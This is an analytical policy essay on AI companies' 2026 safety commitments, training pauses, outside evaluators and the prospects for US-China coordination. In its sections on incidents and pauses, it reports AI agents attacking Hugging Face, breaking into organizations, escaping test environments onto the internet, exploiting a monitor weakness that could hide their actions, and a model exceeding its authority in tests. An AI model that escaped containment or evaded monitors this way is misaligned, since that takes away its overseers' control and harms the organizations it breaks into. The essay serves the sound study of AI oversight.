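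California's SB 53 gives these policies some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

### How researchers scored the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of those commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect threats from its own staff. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

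The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple got 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information about their models with the government.

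These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its models well but said nothing about it got a zero. Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated audio and images, partly because many made no models that produce either. Much of the commitments' wording was also too vague to test. For instance, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how.

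OpenAI had the best score, but about a year and a half after the study's cut-off date, its agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't make the score wrong, because none of the 30 questions covered whether a company could contain its own agents during a test. It suggests that a company can keep most of its promises while a danger those promises don't cover grows.

AI companies have also scored poorly in broader safety ratings. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company scored above a D on preparing for the risks of superhuman AI. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and it grades companies against its reviewers' standards rather than the companies' own promises.

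Some companies kept the Seoul commitments late, and no one could penalize them for it. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and published it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its word, which the company denied.

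### Rewriting the pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, made an unusually firm commitment to pause training or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer stop for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

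Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and everyone may end up less safe. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic says it met one of these goals almost three months early, when it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October. The target was for the system to match everything that hundreds of outside participants had found in exchange for rewards. But Anthropic set this goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

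Other companies had already allowed themselves to relax some commitments depending on what their competitors did. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since October 2024, which the 2026 revision broadened.

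There is a reasonable case for such clauses, because safeguards on one model prevent less harm if a rival is already selling another that helps people make weapons. But the company that wants to release its model also decides how careless its rivals are and how close behind they are. The 2023 pledge didn't depend on Anthropic's opinion of its competitors, so an outsider had a better chance of telling whether the company was keeping it.

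### Deciding when a threshold has been crossed

A safety policy has no effect until the company accepts that it has reached one of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic's policy includes thresholds for automated research, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI. The company discussed this danger in an August 2026 risk report and gave METR a private version along with a lot of internal data.

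In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. According to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in a longer study published the same day that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

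On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold concerning AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on what the company expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, while the filing was about where the research is heading. An earlier version of the filing had already warned that the company might soon meet the threshold, so METR's criticism may not have been what changed its mind.

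This is fairly encouraging. Outsiders saw private evidence and disagreed with the company in public, and the company didn't wait for certainty. But readers can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and help other developers go faster, which would make the danger worse. Both reasons may be genuine, but because both favor redaction, an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered.

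### The pauses of 2026

Companies also held back some of their work in 2026, which nobody could legally have made them do. The table lists the main cases.

| Decision | What the company held back | Duration | What came before | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run resumed on 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | OpenAI's account |
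| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | The discovery that its models had broken into three organizations | Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's escape onto the internet | OpenAI's account, and a partial review by METR and Redwood Research |
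| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority | The model's absence from the market |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | No particular incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's account, and possibly METR's staff inside the company |

OpenAI gave the most detail about the August pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that tightening the company's research systems had caused "great cost and delays", but gives no figure. Automated monitors now check the models' actions, using about 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch. Staff are supposed to stop the work if a monitor flags a serious breach and they can't rule it out within 30 minutes. Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored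 every training run in which models used tools.

The new precautions were not enough. Barely a month after the announcement, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, so OpenAI paused training again. During this second pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its own test environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it found no easy way for agents to also hide their activity from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

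The public did not learn until 23 October that the September pause was over. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses they had found themselves in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So OpenAI decided alone when it was safe to start again, which an airline can't do when the FAA has grounded its fleet.

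OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the decision among the year's safety events and says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns behind it. OpenAI had already paid to train the model and gave up whatever the model would have earned that autumn, although customers could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Of these decisions, this one is the easiest to verify because anyone can see that the model isn't on sale. But holding back a release does not by itself limit how the company's own staff use the model.

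Anthropic's November delay is the only one in the table that the company says was not linked to an incident. Its chief executive explained the delay in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants it to go more slowly. The company moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Anthropic will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied.

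But a delay is hard to judge without the original schedule. If Anthropic had meant to start training in December, waiting six weeks was a real sacrifice, but the company gave up very little if the computers or data would not have been ready until January anyway. Somebody who had seen the company's plans could settle the question, which is one reason both companies' promises to give outsiders access matter so much.

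### Outsiders inside the laboratories

On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-level access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By early December Anthropic had gone much further than OpenAI in carrying out the promise.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that it would pay directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Congress tried to fix the same kind of conflict of interest after Enron.

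The arrangement with METR is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had offices and company computers at Anthropic, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object publicly. The terms followed negotiations in which both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

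OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November, with four organizations. Their assignments differ a great deal:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.
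- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI chose capable groups, but they have far less access than an employee. Apollo's team may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that nobody in the program can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In many cases OpenAI also approves who is on the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy, which would be the most direct way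 to find out whether it keeps its commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo also won the right to publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it was unable to answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not findings that are merely unflattering. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's freedom to explain the limits of its evaluation as an essential condition of the pilot. That freedom at least lets readers distinguish a clean result from a question the evaluators were not allowed to investigate.

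Information from employees poses a harder problem, because Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way. At Boeing, only a few engineers knew the crucial facts about MCAS. In the autumn OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three say the company is retreating from Altman's promise. The published terms support their claim, though the three may well be aggrieved. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they are likely to make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

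Neither Apollo's pilot nor Transluce's was due to finish before late December, so it is too early to judge their findings. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises a public account of its work.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Their companies agreed to keep internal safety controls and have internal and external auditors assess them. AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry. The accord is voluntary, so the government could not fine a company for ignoring it or hold back its models.

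The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI said that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access. A weak industry-wide promise can give a company an easier standard to meet than the one it set for itself.

For now, the legal pressure on AI companies comes from lawsuits and investigations. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and that the company put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies. Cases like these usually end too late for a company to keep the promise in question.

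### Shareholders and computing contracts

Keeping a promise to slow down is becoming more expensive. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over about ten years, and it can't cancel about 80% of that. An opinion piece on Common Dreams, which cites press reports on the company's draft prospectus, argues that such contracts give the company a powerful incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend it.

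Spread evenly over ten years, $518 billion is about $1 billion a week, and Anthropic would owe roughly $800 million of that even if it trained nothing. About $6 billion in bills would therefore come due during a six-week delay. The delay itself would cost much less, because the company could use the same computers to serve customers or do safety research. But the cost would rise quickly if a pause also stopped the company from selling its models, since those sales pay for the computers.

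Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest offering on record. Public shareholders expect growth every quarter, and the prospectus reportedly describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches as inherent to staying at the frontier. The Common Dreams writer wanted Congress to block public offerings by AI developers until it had created a licensing system that included a power to pause training, which no computing contract could override.

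Selling shares also gives a company a reason to be truthful, because it can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors but often faces neither for misleading the readers of a blog post. Anthropic announced in a securities filing, where a false statement would have been risky, that it had met its threshold for automated research. This legal risk protects investors more than the public, but the public can read the filing too.

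Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't. The record of 2026 fits that description for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies stopped valuable work without being ordered to, but most of their pauses followed incidents they had failed to prevent, and the longest pause with a fixed length was six weeks. Anthropic had also dropped its firmest promise before the year's worst incidents, when keeping it might soon have required sacrifices.

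Anthropic announced the November delay eleven days after its shares began trading, so having public shareholders did not stop it from slowing down. However, it had already received the money from the offering. When it reviews the delay in January, it will have to decide whether to ask those shareholders to wait longer, and its competitors have not promised to wait too.

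## Whether limits can hold between rival companies and countries

If Anthropic slows down, it can't make OpenAI or a Chinese developer do the same. Governments have the same problem, because a law passed in Washington does not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Oh Se-jung, a physicist and former president of Seoul National University, called this a classic prisoner's dilemma in the Korea JoongAng Daily, meaning that each side gains by breaking a deal that would leave both better off.

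### A race between two players

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers measure how much each side values the result.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

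Now suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a side that races, and the penalty lowers its payoff by 2. Racing then yields 4 − 2p on average against a rival that restrains itself, and 1 − 2p against a rival that races. Restraint still yields 3 and 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice in both cases when the chance of detection is above one half. At 60%, for example, racing against a restrained rival yields 2.8, compared with 3 for restraint.

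A larger penalty can make up for weaker inspections. With a penalty of 10, a detection rate just above 10% is enough. False alarms raise the detection rate needed, because a side that shows restraint may be penalized too. If inspectors wrongly penalize a restrained side 20% of the time, and the penalty is again 2, they have to catch more than 70% of real violations.

The result also depends on how much the prize is worth. If racing alone were worth 100 instead of 4, a penalty of 2 would make no difference. President Trump seemed to have such a prize in mind in September when he said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish cheating in later rounds, but that threat is weak if one round might settle the contest.

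Fear could change the payoffs in the other direction. If leaders believed that nobody could control a superintelligence, including the country that built it, the payoff from racing alone might be only 2. Restraint would then be the best reply to restraint, even without a penalty. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence hope for this change. Each side would still need good evidence that the other was holding back, because racing would still be the best reply to a rival that races.

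### How aviation gets countries to comply

In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to write rules for civil aviation after the war. They found it easier to agree on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licenses than on routes and fares. "Everybody is against bad weather," joked Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and a US delegate. The United States led in aircraft production and wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, the delegates never really settled this argument and left landing rights to deals between individual countries.

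The resulting Chicago Convention created ICAO, which began work in 1947. ICAO now keeps its standards in 19 annexes, one of which covers accident investigation. National regulators put the standards into law and enforce them. Under Article 33 of the convention, a country must recognize another member's airworthiness certificates and pilot licenses if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. An airline can therefore fly to dozens of countries without each one certifying its aircraft.

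This arrangement requires countries to trust one another's regulators, so ICAO checks them. Since 1999 it has audited whether each member has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and real supervision of its airlines. ICAO can't fine a country or ground its aircraft, but it publishes serious concerns, and other governments act on them. In 2015 it publicly flagged Thailand over how the country's regulator had certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights that year, and ICAO did not remove the flag until 2017.

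The United States also runs its own assessments, which it began in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. The FAA examines the foreign regulator, not each airline. If the regulator falls short of ICAO's standards, that country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and U.S. airlines can't sell seats on those flights as their own. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021. For more than two years, Mexican airlines could not expand in their most important foreign market, while their U.S. competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

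In the terms of the game, audits are the means of detection and lost business is the penalty. Enforcement depends mostly on access to a large market, which a country can restrict without an international police force and without waiting for the rest of the world to agree.

Countries can also stop trusting another country's certificate. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again.

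The United States did the most to shape the international aviation system, but its main rival, the Soviet Union, did not join ICAO until 1970. The rules worked without the Soviet Union for more than 20 years, partly because Soviet airlines flew mostly at home and to allied countries. An AI agreement without China would have a much larger gap.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies or individual models. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt minimum safety rules and show that its regulator enforced them.

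Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. These restrictions would resemble the FAA's limits on foreign airlines, but Trager and colleagues suggest adding a useful rule that makes enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with a violator would then put its own certificate at risk. This would counter the usual temptation to keep trading and let other countries bear the cost of punishing the violator.

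National regulators would deal with the companies, which would reduce the risk of foreign inspectors learning trade secrets. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the international organization to monitor companies for them. A small group of countries could start the system and admit others later.

The plan has large gaps, some of them deliberate. It excludes AI built under the direct authority of armies and intelligence agencies, because Trager and colleagues expected military arms control to be slower and harder. It also requires agreement on minimum standards, which do not exist yet. The ban on imports would be hard to enforce because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, whereas an airport can easily identify a Mexican airliner. Blocking sales of the AI service itself would be more practical.

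Singapore has given the aviation model some political support. Its government has suggested that AI may eventually need a similar regime. It also proposed a framework convention at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 and, like Germany, called for mandatory testing and incident reporting. Dennis Yap, who runs a Singaporean AI start-up, told The Straits Times that the United States and China both trust Singapore enough for it to become a neutral place to get AI checked. Alan Tan, an aviation law professor at the National University of Singapore, can imagine a UN treaty and an agency like ICAO. But he thinks the United States and China have to start the process, and that any attempt without them will fail.

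### A biological weapons treaty without inspectors

Biology's international rules are weaker than aviation's. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has nearly 190 members but no body to verify that they comply. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto.

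The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and ran Biopreparat anyway. Western governments learned how large the program was mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia's president admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The treaty changed the Soviet government's incentives very little, because inspectors had almost no chance of detecting a violation and there was no automatic penalty.

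Countries spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of biodefense laboratories and drug companies. AI developers could make the same objection, but it does not rule out inspections under every treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organization with about 500 staff that inspects chemical plants under rules meant to protect confidential business information.

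The prohibitions on human cloning and heritable gene editing rest mainly on national laws. They have mostly held because governments see little advantage in being first to clone a person. Governments would rather hold back together than race alone, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma over cloning, but few see advanced AI that way.

### Why market access would work less well for AI

An international airline has to land in other countries to do business, so each of those countries can turn it away. But a model can be useful without leaving the country that built it, so a government that uses AI to design weapons, break into computers or speed up research doesn't need a foreign certificate. The United States and China also have large domestic markets, which would soften the loss of foreign customers.

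Limits are also harder to maintain because models are easy to copy. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Someone could steal it, or its developer could publish it for anyone to download. Trager and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so companies and countries that could never build a frontier model can still use a copy.

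Exclusion from foreign markets would hurt a commercial developer that needs worldwide sales to pay for its computers, so the threat of exclusion might persuade companies to test consumer products and report incidents. It is much less likely to restrain a government that believes its security is at stake.

### What chips and data centers could reveal

Training an AI system is easier to observe than using one, because training takes so many specialized chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those used for AI. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry that would give each AI chip a unique identification number and record its owner. A regulator could then see who had enough chips for a large training run.

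Oh doubts that monitoring would work, because private companies do most AI development and data centers are much smaller than uranium enrichment plants. Regroup Playbook also argues that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible for software that people can easily copy. This is a strong objection to monitoring finished models but a weaker one to monitoring training.

An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. Including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. It would need a large power connection and leave records of its orders for chips and equipment. The same run would take about 500 years on 16 of these chips.

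Even after finding the chips, an inspector would need records of the work to know what they are used for, and companies and armies have strong reasons to hide those records. A data center can serve customers in the morning and train a new model at night, and a developer could divide a training run among several sites. Better training methods also keep reducing the number of chips required, so a registry would have to cover smaller and smaller sites.

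It would also have to include chips that China makes for itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Even if he is right, monitoring based on American and Taiwanese chips would become less useful as Chinese chipmakers catch up. The chance of detecting a very large training run today may well be better than even, but it is probably much lower for a stolen model or a secret improvement in training methods.

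### The antitrust problem for companies

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes limits first among companies and then among countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

1. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
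3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He thinks that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

An agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as one to restrict output or slow innovation. Criminal violations carry fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

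A good motive may not be a legal defense for rivals who agree to limit competition. An American engineers' society once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. One reason for suspicion is that competitors who agree to slow down may be holding back something the public needs. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. The companies settled and agreed not to do so.

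Existing antitrust exemptions offer only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and production, and it can limit damages to the actual loss if companies notify the government. An agreement to train more slowly is hard to classify as either research or production. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let frontier companies discuss joint limits, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

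PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies fear an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the whole plan would create a cartel. The worry is reasonable, since executives allowed to meet about training speeds could also discuss prices. A narrow waiver could limit this danger by covering only published agreements that an official had approved.

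However, a waiver would only let the companies talk, and would not punish one that agreed to slow down and then secretly raced. In his essay, Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. Regulation also avoids most of the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying the government instead of a deal with its competitors. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his ideas for Congress have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. An American law would also leave Chinese companies free to race.

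### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September, the US and Chinese governments both rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Trump said a slowdown could let China overtake the United States. Beijing compared the call to a Cold War playbook, and the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Chinese and American teams, however, had already discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) called this the countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

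At the end of the visit, on 25 September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange planned for November. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that for the channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on and assign technical staff to handle them. The United States has no federal law requiring companies to report such incidents.

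A hotline would be useful mainly for preventing a mistake from escalating, but it can't verify that either side is restraining itself. For example, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

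Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Xi called for more coordination against its risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. It is unconfirmed whether officials also held a separate formal session of the dialogue in November.

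Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Neither government has said how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. So far the understanding has no known way to detect violations and no penalty for them. That makes it weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention, which is at least a written treaty.

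The United States has a possible penalty in its control over chips, but it does not use that control to reward restraint. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including those they rent in overseas data centers. These limits are meant to preserve the American lead, so China can't escape them by adopting better safety rules. In the game, a penalty changes a player's choice only if the player can avoid it by showing restraint. Trager and colleagues would let certified countries buy chips, which would give China a reason to comply but might also help it catch up.

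Amodei wants to keep the chip restrictions while seeking coordination. According to thezvi, his follow-up essay argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A country that is two years ahead can wait six months without losing its lead. But for Beijing, an agreement on these terms could mean accepting second place permanently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

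### Proposals at the United Nations

Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September mentioned AI, and proposed many different remedies. Regroup Playbook lists a risk-assessment framework from the Secretary-General, global principles from Britain, a convention from Türkiye and an agreement on autonomous weapons from Austria. More than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human direction and agreed to explore whether it needs a new institution. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where all its members can discuss governance, but neither can inspect a developer or restrict a country's trade.

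Regroup Playbook favors an "ICAO for AI" modeled on aviation's 1944 compromise. All countries would work on common safety rules, while smaller groups negotiated over export controls and access to computing power. This separation was possible in aviation because a shared standard for weather reports did not decide whether British or American airlines got the best routes. A limit on how fast companies may improve their models would directly affect who leads in AI, so it can't be separated from commercial and military rivalry in the same way.

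Other rules would be easier to separate from the question of who may build the most capable system. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how quickly to report one and how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. Neither country would have to slow down to do that, and their regulators would get some practice judging each other's evidence.
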